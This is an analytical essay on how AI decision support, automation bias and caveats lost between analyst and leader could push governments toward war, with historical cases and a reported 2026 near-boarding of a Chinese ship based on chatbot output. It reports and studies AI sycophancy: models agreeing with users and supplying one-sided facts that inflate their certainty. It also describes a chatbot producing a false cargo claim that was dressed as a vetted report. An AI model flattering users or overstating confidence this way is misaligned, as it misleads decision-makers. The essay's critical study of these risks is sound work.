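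An officer can check an explanation of a target against a photograph, but an explanation of why the neighbour's engineers will need ten days is much harder to check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes how a language model can make its forecast seem more credible by explaining it fluently.

### Patriot and Vincennes

Two American air-defence disasters show that crews can fail in opposite ways with similar technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the army's Patriot system with the navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help identify them, and can fire without a human command if the crew chooses that setting.

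During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three people. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year, the system needed a person's approval to fire, and the crew gave it without any real check on the target.

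The navy's training and doctrine for AEGIS gave more weight to the crew's judgement. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

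Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the crew rejected the system's output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. The 2024 paper says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. That sounds more like misreading than distrust. If the crew believed AEGIS was showing an attack, trusting it more would not have saved the airliner.

The president's staff could make either mistake. They might approve a false report that the neighbour is briefly vulnerable because the system is usually right. Or, having waited two years for the neighbour to weaken, they might take a correct report of reduced radar activity to mean that the network is broken. Better software would help with the first mistake but do little about the second.

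### From seven seconds to a decision for war

A government deciding on war has days or weeks, so many people can object and an adviser can ask for another satellite pass. The extra time should help, but only if people use it to check the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task.

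Checking also takes effort, even when there is time for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. To challenge the president's page, a staff officer would have to find other evidence, persuade busy colleagues to look at it and perhaps delay a meeting.

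The aircraft experiments may understate over-reliance on machine advice. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. The president's advisers had no such protection, because they saw the page before they began discussing a war that none of them had proposed.

They also had less to compare it with. The measure of automation bias left out the five harder pictures, in which one identifying feature was completely hidden, because nobody could reliably tell whether the advice was right. A forecast of the neighbour's repairs is more like those pictures. In the experiment with 9,000 people, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder trials, though they could hardly identify the easier aircraft either.

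A president who trusts a wrong forecast of an adversary's repair time may not be showing automation bias, because the term applies only if the person could have known better. The president could have asked how often such forecasts had come true, but could not have worked out the correct repair time by studying the forecast more closely. Teaching leaders to spot a machine's errors won't help much with errors they can't detect when they have to decide.

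Even a slow decision involving many people can rest on one unexamined output. In their 2024 paper, Kahn and colleagues describe how faulty accounting software led the British Post Office to wrongly prosecute 736 of its branch managers. The software wasn't AI, but investigators, lawyers and courts all had time to ask whether hundreds of managers had really turned to theft, and there was substantial evidence that the software was at fault. This is one notorious failure, and the Post Office had its own reasons to defend the software, so it can't show how often institutions behave this way.

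Feedback is probably the most important difference. Lushenko cites research suggesting that people's trust in AI often starts high and declines as they see it make mistakes. A targeting officer may learn within hours that the system confused a bus with a missile launcher. A leader who receives an assessment of a window once in several years, and may never find out whether it was right, cannot learn this way. The leader must therefore rely on what others say about the system's reliability. The cadets followed this kind of information even though it was worthless.

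## How doubts are lost between the analyst and the leader

A president seldom reads a model's raw answer. An analyst condenses it, editors at an intelligence agency turn it into a finished report, and an official describes the report in a meeting, perhaps in five minutes. Each of them has to shorten what they received, and the caveats are usually the easiest part to cut.

### From the model's answer to the decision

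Suppose the estimate of the neighbour's air defences had reached the president by this longer route. The wording in the table is invented, but an honest and fairly careful person might make any of the changes it shows.

| Step | Wording | What the reader no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Unless the crews have switched off their radars to hide them, there is an 85 per cent chance that the network is down. Judging by one earlier changeover, repairs may take ten days. | |
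| Analyst's summary | There is an 85 per cent chance that the network is down. Repairs should take ten days. | The crews may be hiding; the ten days rest on a single case |
| Agency's report | The network is very likely down and will probably return in ten days. | The number; that a model produced it |
| Oral briefing | Their air defences are down, and we expect them back in ten days. | That the outage is itself an estimate |
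| Decision | We have ten days. | That the repair time is a forecast; that nobody has assessed the war |

The doubt the analyst cut matters most. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the crews are only hiding, the chance that the network is down is about 60 per cent (0.7 × 0.85). With the other three links unchanged, the chance of a successful attack falls from 0.36 to 0.25. That is below the 0.28 the president needed even when convinced the window was closing for good.

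By 2024, Fortune reported, thousands of analysts across the American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries and answers follow-up questions. The annotations help only if the analyst reads the sources behind them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites Wharton research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and sometimes relied on an answer they knew to be wrong. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from acting on the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. An analyst with a hunch that the radars look too quiet may not bother to write it down beside a precise percentage.

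Agencies failed to pass on doubts long before they had language models. In early 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba. David Gray, the officer in charge, thought the chance of success was about 30 per cent. The paper that went to President Kennedy called it a "fair chance", which suggests better odds. In October 2002 the American agencies wrote a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and a shorter version for the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had left out many of the caveats, along with references to the agencies that disagreed.

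Leaders can also dismiss a doubt that the briefer states clearly, as President Trump seems to have done with General Caine's warnings before the attack on Iran.

Some doubts have to be left out, because a leader can't read everything and the two caveats that matter are easy to miss among 40. But people tend to cut caveats to make a report shorter and more readable, when they should keep the ones that would change the decision.

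### The Chinese ship

The best-documented recent case of a false estimate moving through this chain became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report, circulated across the American military that spring during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

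Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military had planned to intercept the ship. Only two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, and only two described military aircraft already in the air, according to the part of CNN's text reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials did not look harder at the report until just before the operation. They then found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

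According to CNN's reporting, as described by Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to write up that conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report.

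That second use may have done as much harm as the first. Officers who see the standard format assume that somebody has weighed the sources, because for decades the people who wrote such reports had to work through the evidence. A language model can put any text into that format in seconds, even if the text is wrong. Commanders could therefore have read the report carefully without learning that its main claim came from a chatbot.

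Much about the incident is still unknown. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the destination either. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) points out that the public doesn't know exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials discovered the mistake. The public also doesn't know how the analyst worded the question, whether the chatbot expressed any doubt that the analyst left out, or how senior the officers who ordered the preparations were. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made the cargo up. But the chatbot could also have produced the same report by misreading a genuine intercept or relying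 on a false post on a public website.

All four sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. "Almost started a war" is one person's opinion. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but China could have responded with a protest, sanctions or a seizure of its own.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating she found the story all too believable. She said bad intelligence officers have always failed to report the uncertainty in their data, or even to ask where the data came from. She thinks AI makes this worse because "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of its sources. Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That description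 fits only if the analyst could have found the mistake by checking the manifest, and nobody has said publicly whether that was possible.

The officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, and people who think human review is an adequate safeguard can fairly cite this. But the review came when aircraft were already flying, and a claim about cargo is unusually easy to check, by comparing it with shipping records or, in the end, opening the hold. An official who doubted the president's ten-day outage would have no comparable way to check it.

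It is hard to say how common such errors are. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. Schuler adds that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the output. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that three Democratic senators asked for investigations, partly to find out whether there had been other serious failures that the government had not disclosed. Calculating an error rate would require both a full list of failures and a count of the AI-assisted reports that were right.

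### A note that nobody read

On the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to Keating, it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Citing a Los Angeles Times report, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says investigators found two central failures. Staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information with one another.

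The ship case began with a false claim that spread easily. In Minab, somebody had written down the correct information, but it never reached the people choosing targets. Maven's role is unclear. Keating says outdated data was the likely cause, and that Palantir has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

That kind of change is one reason to think software could preserve doubts better than people do. A database can permanently attach an analyst's note to a target and display it whenever someone opens the file. It could do the same with the condition about hidden radars. But a minister who hears the estimate in a meeting won't learn about the note unless the briefer mentions it.

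### Why agreeable models make people more certain

A sycophantic model can remove doubts before an analyst writes anything. Sycophancy probably comes mainly from the same training on human ratings that makes models sound too sure. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that both people and the models trained to imitate their ratings sometimes rated a well-written answer that matched the user's view above a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

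Several experiments have since measured how this affects users. In one, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,000 people talk to chatbots about political subjects such as gun control. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People still preferred the agreeable chatbot, and they thought it was unbiased and the challenging one was biased. The agreeable chatbot made people more certain mainly by giving them one-sided facts, not by complimenting them. A defence ministry that asked its supplier for a less flattering tone might therefore remove the compliments, which users notice, but leave the one-sided facts that mislead them.

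Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied AI advice about personal conflicts. Participants who received agreeable answers became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again. If leaders react the same way, they will ask most often for the system whose answers support what they already believe.

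In February 2026 Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton published an experiment built on a puzzle with a right answer, so they could measure accuracy as well as confidence. They adapted an old puzzle in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and try to work out the rule that produced them. Someone who guesses "numbers that rise by two" may take 8, 10, 12 as confirmation, although the real rule might be "any even numbers". The 557 participants told an AI system their guess and received further examples. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the guess, and its users found the rule about as rarely, and were about as overconfident, as users of a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. People who received examples drawn at random from the real rule found it about five times as often. Washington Technology quotes the researchers comparing the ordinary chatbot's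 effect to that of confirming evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

None of the examples in that experiment had to be false. An analyst who suspects that the radars are broken could ask a model for relevant reports and receive six accurate ones about spare parts and repair depots. The same database might also contain a report of crews rehearsing radio silence, but the analyst would never see it.

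All three experiments used members of the public and short conversations. Intelligence officers learn to look for evidence against their own view, so they may resist better, as the West Point cadets did with wrong advice about aircraft. No published experiment has tested whether heads of government resist better than the public.

### How a leading question returns as confirmation

A leader can influence the model's answer without using the model. Suppose the president asks the defence minister how badly the outage would hurt the neighbour in a war. The minister's office asks the intelligence agency what weaknesses the outage creates. An analyst there asks the model to list the neighbour's main vulnerabilities during the ten days, and it lists eight. The president then hears that the intelligence staff have identified eight vulnerabilities. Nobody has asked whether the outage is real, although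 the people who passed the question down were only doing their jobs.

The effect of a direct question can be calculated. Suppose the president is 60 per cent sure this is the last window and asks, "This is our last chance, isn't it?" In the earlier calculation, attacking became the better choice once the president was about 73 per cent sure.

An independent adviser might agree 80 per cent of the time when it really is the last window and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. After such an adviser agrees, the president should be 86 per cent sure:

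(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

A sycophantic model might agree that this is the last window 95 per cent of the time when it is and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't. By the same formula, the model's agreement should raise the president's confidence by only four points, from 60 to 64 per cent, which is too little to justify the attack. A president who mistakes the model for an independent adviser becomes 26 points more confident, reaching 86 per cent and crossing the threshold for attack.

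If the sycophantic model disagreed, the president's belief should fall to 27 per cent, because such a model rarely contradicts its user without a reason. Staff can also easily expose the problem by asking the reverse question, "There will be other chances, won't there?" If the model agrees both times, neither answer is evidence.

### How sure officials and analysts are without AI

The people in this chain make errors too, and an AI system could improve on them. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested about 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners, most of them on courses at military colleges. The officials gave probabilities for tens of thousands of statements about international affairs, and they were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true less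 than 60 per cent of the time. They also gave too high a probability to many false statements, so the wording of a question may influence officials much as it influences a model.

By that standard, Claude Opus 4.5 looks respectable, since 14 of the 20 answers it gave with above 90 per cent confidence were right. But the questions were different, so the two figures don't show which would do better on the same task.

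In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), by contrast, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian government intelligence unit and found them largely accurate. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, and their probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. Their errors were mostly underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were less extreme than their record justified. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy, which is the reverse of the usual laboratory pattern.

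The two studies are compatible because they tested different people under different conditions. Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, many of them on subjects outside their work, and nothing depended on their answers. The Canadian analysts were specialists writing for the government. They chose what to forecast, which may have made the questions easier, and they knew that superiors would read their work and might remember a mistake. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability may explain the analysts' caution. If so, good calibration depends partly on the procedure around the analysts, and an agency could lose it by putting a chatbot's conclusion straight into a finished report, as seems to have happened with the Chinese ship.

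Leaders can also misjudge a probability when cautious people and an overconfident model produce reports that look the same. A minister who has read the unit's work for years may have learned that its "80 per cent" usually means nearer to 90. That adjustment is right for the analysts, but it makes the error larger when the number comes from a model whose figures are already too high. To adjust in the right direction, the minister needs to know who or what produced the number, and in the invented chain the agency's editors removed that information.

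Friedman's result is more relevant to the ministers and generals at the top of the chain, who judge matters outside their own field. It suggests that even when an estimate is well calibrated, the leaders who read it will often be inclined to feel more certain than the analyst who wrote it.

### When leaders come to believe that war is near

Leaders may also become more confident once they believe that war is coming, whether or not it is. In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue that this belief changes how leaders think in the same way that making a decision does. In the psychological model they apply, people compare options fairly even-handedly before deciding. Afterwards they think about how to carry out the choice, and in experiments they become more optimistic, less open to contrary information and more inclined to overrate their control over events.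 Johnson and Tierney use the theory to explain why European leaders who had worried about their prospects in peacetime became more confident in the summer of 1914.

On this theory, a forecast that a window will close in ten days could do harm beyond its effect on the odds. It might convince the president that war is now inevitable, and from then on the president would ask how to attack instead of whether to. A decision-support system asked "Which night is best?" will compare nights. The staff might keep getting accurate answers that leave out the reasons for not attacking, because no one is asking whether to attack anymore.

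Confident leaders are more likely to choose war, so finding confidence on the eve of war doesn't prove that the approach of war produced it. Leaders who are about to fight also have good reasons to sound sure in public, such as keeping up morale or frightening the enemy. Sometimes they are more confident because they have learned something new, such as an ally's promise of support. And most of the experiments concern small personal decisions made by one person, while a government contains people who reach the point of no return at different times or never reach it.

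The historical evidence is mixed. Admiral Yamamoto kept his doubts about a long war while planning the attack on Pearl Harbor. In Washington in February 2026, Vice-President Vance and General Caine kept raising problems until late in the discussions, yet nobody made a real attempt to stop the president at the end. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they could see he had made up his mind. A proper test would need private estimates from the same leaders at several dates before a war, and such records are rare. Systems that log each question a leader's staff asks could one day provide some of them.

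### Rival agencies with rival systems

Governments have long used competing agencies to find errors, and each agency could run its own AI system. Whether this helps depends on what the leader does when the agencies disagree.

Suppose two systems each catch 90 per cent of real windows and wrongly flag 10 per cent of other months, as the earlier alarm tool did. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that real windows again exist in 2 per cent of months.

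| The leader believes in a window when | Real windows caught | False alarms in months without a window | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems report one | 81% | 1% | 62% |
| Either system reports one | 99% | 19% | 10% |

With one system, about 16 per cent of the alarms were right. Adding a second system helps a great deal if the leader requires both systems to agree. But a leader who listens to whichever agency reports the welcome news ends up worse informed than with a single system, and can still truthfully say that an intelligence agency supports the decision.

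Agreement between systems is also less useful if they make the same mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that militaries which rely on common AI architectures lose the variety of thought they need to recognise deception and surprise. They did not measure this, but their claim has support from the tests in which three leading models together were worth little more than one independent forecaster. The lack of a common system, which CNN's sources described, may therefore have one advantage, provided the agencies' products don't all run on the same few models.

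Rivalry can also change what the agencies report. If the president keeps inviting back the agency whose system finds windows of vulnerability, the others will notice. Their analysts could get their own systems to find more windows by rewriting a prompt or lowering an alarm threshold, without fabricating any evidence. After a few years, the competition would have favored reports that agree with the president, much as training on user ratings favors AI models that agree with users.

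The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002 shows that leaders can repeat a mistaken claim even after experts have disputed it. The CIA believed that Iraq was buying the tubes for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government, thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them. The classified estimate recorded these dissents, but senior officials still cited the tubes in public as evidence of a nuclear programme, and the United States invaded in March 2003. Inspectors later found no revived nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes had most likely been for rockets.

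## When machine advice could tip a decision to attack

An AI system can overstate an adversary's weakness without changing what a government does. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American research organisation, considered six ways AI might lead to war. AI could give a state an advantage that its leaders see as a new opportunity for aggression, or make leaders so afraid of a rival's coming advantage that they attack first. It could make leaders expect fewer losses from aggression, or cause upheaval at home that they try to distract from by attacking abroad. AI systems could also take military action by accident, and decision-support tools could give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

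They concluded that these scenarios were unlikely to lead directly to a major war. Leaders usually try to manage a crisis, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight further limit the risk. But the conclusion is about major wars, and the president with the radar page might expect a short air campaign. They also reached it before February 2026, when the American president broke off negotiations to attack Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to deter him.

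### Leaders who trust their own judgement

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that heads of government, few of whom doubt their own judgement, would not follow a machine into nuclear war against their own view, since they wouldn't even let one choose a Supreme Court justice. Voters would object too. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. In China one man holds the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and he has little reason to share it with software. A study of more than 9,000 requests from the Chinese military for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

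This argument is convincing when the advice contradicts a leader's own judgment, because a self-confident leader may reject it. It is much less convincing when the advice agrees with the leader, since self-confidence doesn't make leaders check advice they like. A president who already favours an attack doesn't need to defer to the page about the radars, and can use it to win over a doubtful finance minister.

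A system can also influence leaders who never see its output. Officers choose which of 40 reports go into the president's folder and which options go on the slide. If they ask a language model how to use the outage, it may suggest a raid, a blockade and a full air campaign. The president can then use independent judgement only to choose among three kinds of attack. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. Leaders who receive more information also depend more on whoever sorted it.

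Some senior officers want this kind of help. The wargaming researcher Jacquelyn Schneider says combatant commanders, who run American operations in whole regions of the world, have told her they want someone who can "take all the results from a war game" and draw on them in a crisis (Futurism, relaying a Politico article). Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "decision laundering" among five ways that wargames run by language models can fail. The term would fit a staff that reruns the simulation until it recommends the plan they already favour.

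Nobody has measured how much the drafting of options sways a head of government, so the reply to the sceptics rests on how staffs work and on experiments with less powerful people.

### Nuclear and conventional thresholds

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, doubt that AI will make a nuclear first strike attractive. Nuclear powers try to keep a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive an attack and retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, and that one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, driving their mobile launchers faster or playing recordings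 of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

It is very hard to be nearly certain of destroying every target when there are many of them. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 95 per cent for each launcher, the chance would be less than 1 per cent. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads would leave about 30. Nobody could test in advance whether an AI system had located all the warheads, and Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an adviser who said it had done so with complete certainty.

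*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could remove this protection. Even then, a leader would have to stake the country's survival on an untested system. If failure were worth −10,000 on the earlier scale, the hypothetical president would need a 98 per cent chance of success to justify attacking, even after deciding that this was the last chance to attack.

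Conventional attacks require far less certainty of success than a nuclear first strike. An air force that destroys 95 per cent of an enemy's air-defence batteries with ordinary bombs has done extremely well, because the surviving batteries may shoot down a few aircraft but can't destroy a capital. Leaders have often attacked on far worse odds. An AI system that overstates the chance of success by 20 percentage points would rarely make a nuclear first strike look acceptable, but it could easily do so for an air campaign.

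Nuclear weapons may make smaller wars more likely. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* traces this idea to the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely. Nuclear threats also don't always protect the nuclear forces themselves. In 2025 Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Moscow had long insisted a conventional attack on such forces could provoke a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so the raid doesn't show that a state at peace would take the same risk.

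A government might also attack because it fears losing its own deterrent. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a RAND working group worried that AI analysis of more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". It could attack without being nearly certain of success if it believed waiting was worse.

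*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) predicts that nuclear states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike forces. A confident state has time to check a warning, while one that fears losing its forces in the first few minutes has more reason to let machines speed up its response. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test the theory because militaries have only begun to put AI into nuclear systems. If the theory is right, an assessment that a nuclear rival is briefly vulnerable could do harm even if its readers never attack, because the rival might learn of it and automate more of its own warning system.

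### How better information can prevent a war or start one

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength. If better tools brought the two estimates together, they should make war rarer. Army Technology reported in 2018 that RAND researchers saw this as a possible long-term benefit, because more accurate intelligence would make leaders less likely to misread their rivals. Sarah Kreps likewise thinks that very capable AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that faster analysis in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to de-escalate, though the same systems might raise false alarms.

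A simple bargaining model shows how this works and when it fails. Two states are dividing something worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 8. Each will accept a deal only if it expects to do at least as well as it would in a war.

| Beliefs about the president's chance of winning | Least the president will accept | Most the neighbour will give up | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
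| President 60%, neighbour 40% | 52 | 48 | No |
| Both 50% | 42 | 58 | Yes |
| President 70%, neighbour 50% | 62 | 58 | No |
| Both 70% | 62 | 78 | Yes |

In the first row, the two sides are too optimistic to agree, and a tool that moved both to 50 per cent would make a deal possible. In the third row, the president has discovered that the neighbour's radars are off, and 70 per cent is the correct figure. This discovery rules out a deal that was possible when both sides believed 50 per cent, because the neighbour doesn't know what the president knows. The two sides could agree again if the president revealed the discovery, but the president would then lose the advantage.

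So accurate information prevents wars most reliably when both sides have it. Winter-Levy says rivals would notice new sensors all over the ocean, but may not notice when a state gets much better at processing intelligence it already collects. Decision-support software is therefore likely to produce the kind of private advantage described in the third row.

AI may also make military strength harder to judge. Analysts can count ships and tanks, but AI Frontiers points out that they can't easily measure how good a rival's AI is or how much it would help in battle. Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, even though bombers and missiles are easier to assess than software.

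Leo Keay argues more modestly in a RUSI article that staffs could use AI to examine millions of scenarios instead of a handful. That could help the president see how a ten-day raid could become a two-year war. But a staff looking for a way to attack could search the same scenarios for the few in which everything goes well.

### How much AI help improves human forecasts

On average, people forecast better with an AI assistant. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six questions about future events. Some could consult a GPT-4 assistant that followed the methods of superforecasters, while others had a GPT-4 assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older model that gave no predictions. Both GPT-4 assistants made people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group's.

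The overconfident assistant's success supports the sceptics, because it suggests that people can learn from a flawed adviser without copying its flaws. But one of the six questions had an unusually large effect on the results. Without it, the careful assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the overconfident one by 29 per cent, so the quality of the advice probably did matter. The participants also had no stake in the answers, while a president may badly want one answer to be true.

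*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023), by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, reports an experiment that predates modern language models and covered more questions, many of them about world politics. Over eight months, 1,085 people worked on 398 questions, and some of them could see forecasts from statistical models. The combined human and machine forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group without machine predictions. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine predictions also did better than those who saw only historical data.

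Later evidence is less favourable to such partnerships. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and pairs tended to lose accuracy when the AI was the stronger partner. The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people, so an ordinary official who adjusts such a system's forecast may well make it worse.

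Military commanders might gain more from help with their reasoning than from a numerical estimate. Sjøgren (2022) concluded from 30 interviews with current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers that they rely on professional judgement, discretion and intuition in planning. Good intuition is specific to one kind of problem and takes years of practice, with chances to fail safely and find out why. Radiologists get that practice by reading thousands of X-rays, but generals start too few wars to learn this way. An AI system could give a general realistic exercises, or prompt the general to state what a plan assumes about the second month of fighting. This would help, but a general who practises against a simulation with the wrong assumptions would learn the wrong intuitions.

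### Real windows and the cost of doubt

Reports that an adversary is briefly vulnerable are sometimes correct, and a government that dismissed them all would eventually suffer for it. In October 1973 Israeli military intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing and still thought an attack unlikely. A costly alert that spring, when no attack came, may have made leaders reluctant to call up the reserves again. The two armies attacked on 6 October, and Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days.

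AI could also create real windows of vulnerability. Winter-Levy says dangerous windows of opportunity would appear if AI gave one state new abilities faster than its rivals could adapt, perhaps because their bureaucracies were slow. A tool that detected such a gap would be right, and leaders told to discount everything it produced would make worse estimates.

Horowitz describes how this kind of excessive doubt could arise. People often think a new technology works better than it does, and they stop looking for its errors. Later it may improve faster than its reputation, and people then use it too little, which he calls a trust gap. An officer who learned to distrust a forecasting system in 2025 might ignore a much better one in 2027.

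Doubt can also lead to large losses on the earlier scale. If waiting is worth −80 and an attack has an even chance of success, a president who wrongly rejects the estimate loses 55 points. But if waiting is worth only −10, rejecting the estimate is the right decision. The harm from doubting the adversary's weakness too much therefore depends on how dangerous waiting is, and that danger is usually less certain than the weakness.

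Leaders can also take a report seriously without attacking. On the morning of 6 October the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, had firm warning of war and ordered a large call-up of reserves, but refused a preemptive air strike, partly to keep American support. A call-up costs money and may alarm the other side, but governments can reverse it if the warning is wrong, so a leader can justify acting on much weaker evidence when the response is defensive.

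### When the advice would be decisive

Machine advice is most likely to change a decision when the leadership is closely divided. Suppose five members of a nine-member cabinet oppose an attack and four support it. If each opponent independently had a 10 per cent chance of accepting a wrong recommendation to attack, roughly the rate estimated for the West Point cadets, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would switch and create a majority for war. If seven ministers opposed the attack, three would have to switch, and the chance would be only 3 per cent. The real figures would differ because ministers deciding on war are not in the same position as cadets identifying aircraft, and ministers influence one another. A leader who decides alone can be just as close to switching if the estimated odds are near the break-even point.

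The leader must also have an option for attack whose consequences seem tolerable if the estimate is wrong. A conventional air strike can seem to be such an option, especially if advisers say the attack can stop after the first night.

A short deadline makes the advice harder to resist. AI Frontiers describes a tendency for leaders to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. New missiles that manoeuvre around radar could cut the time to respond to a nuclear attack from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. The invented president has ten days, but the air force will want several of them to prepare.

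The last condition is the lack of an independent check. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He had only minutes, but he could check the alert against his own expectation that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

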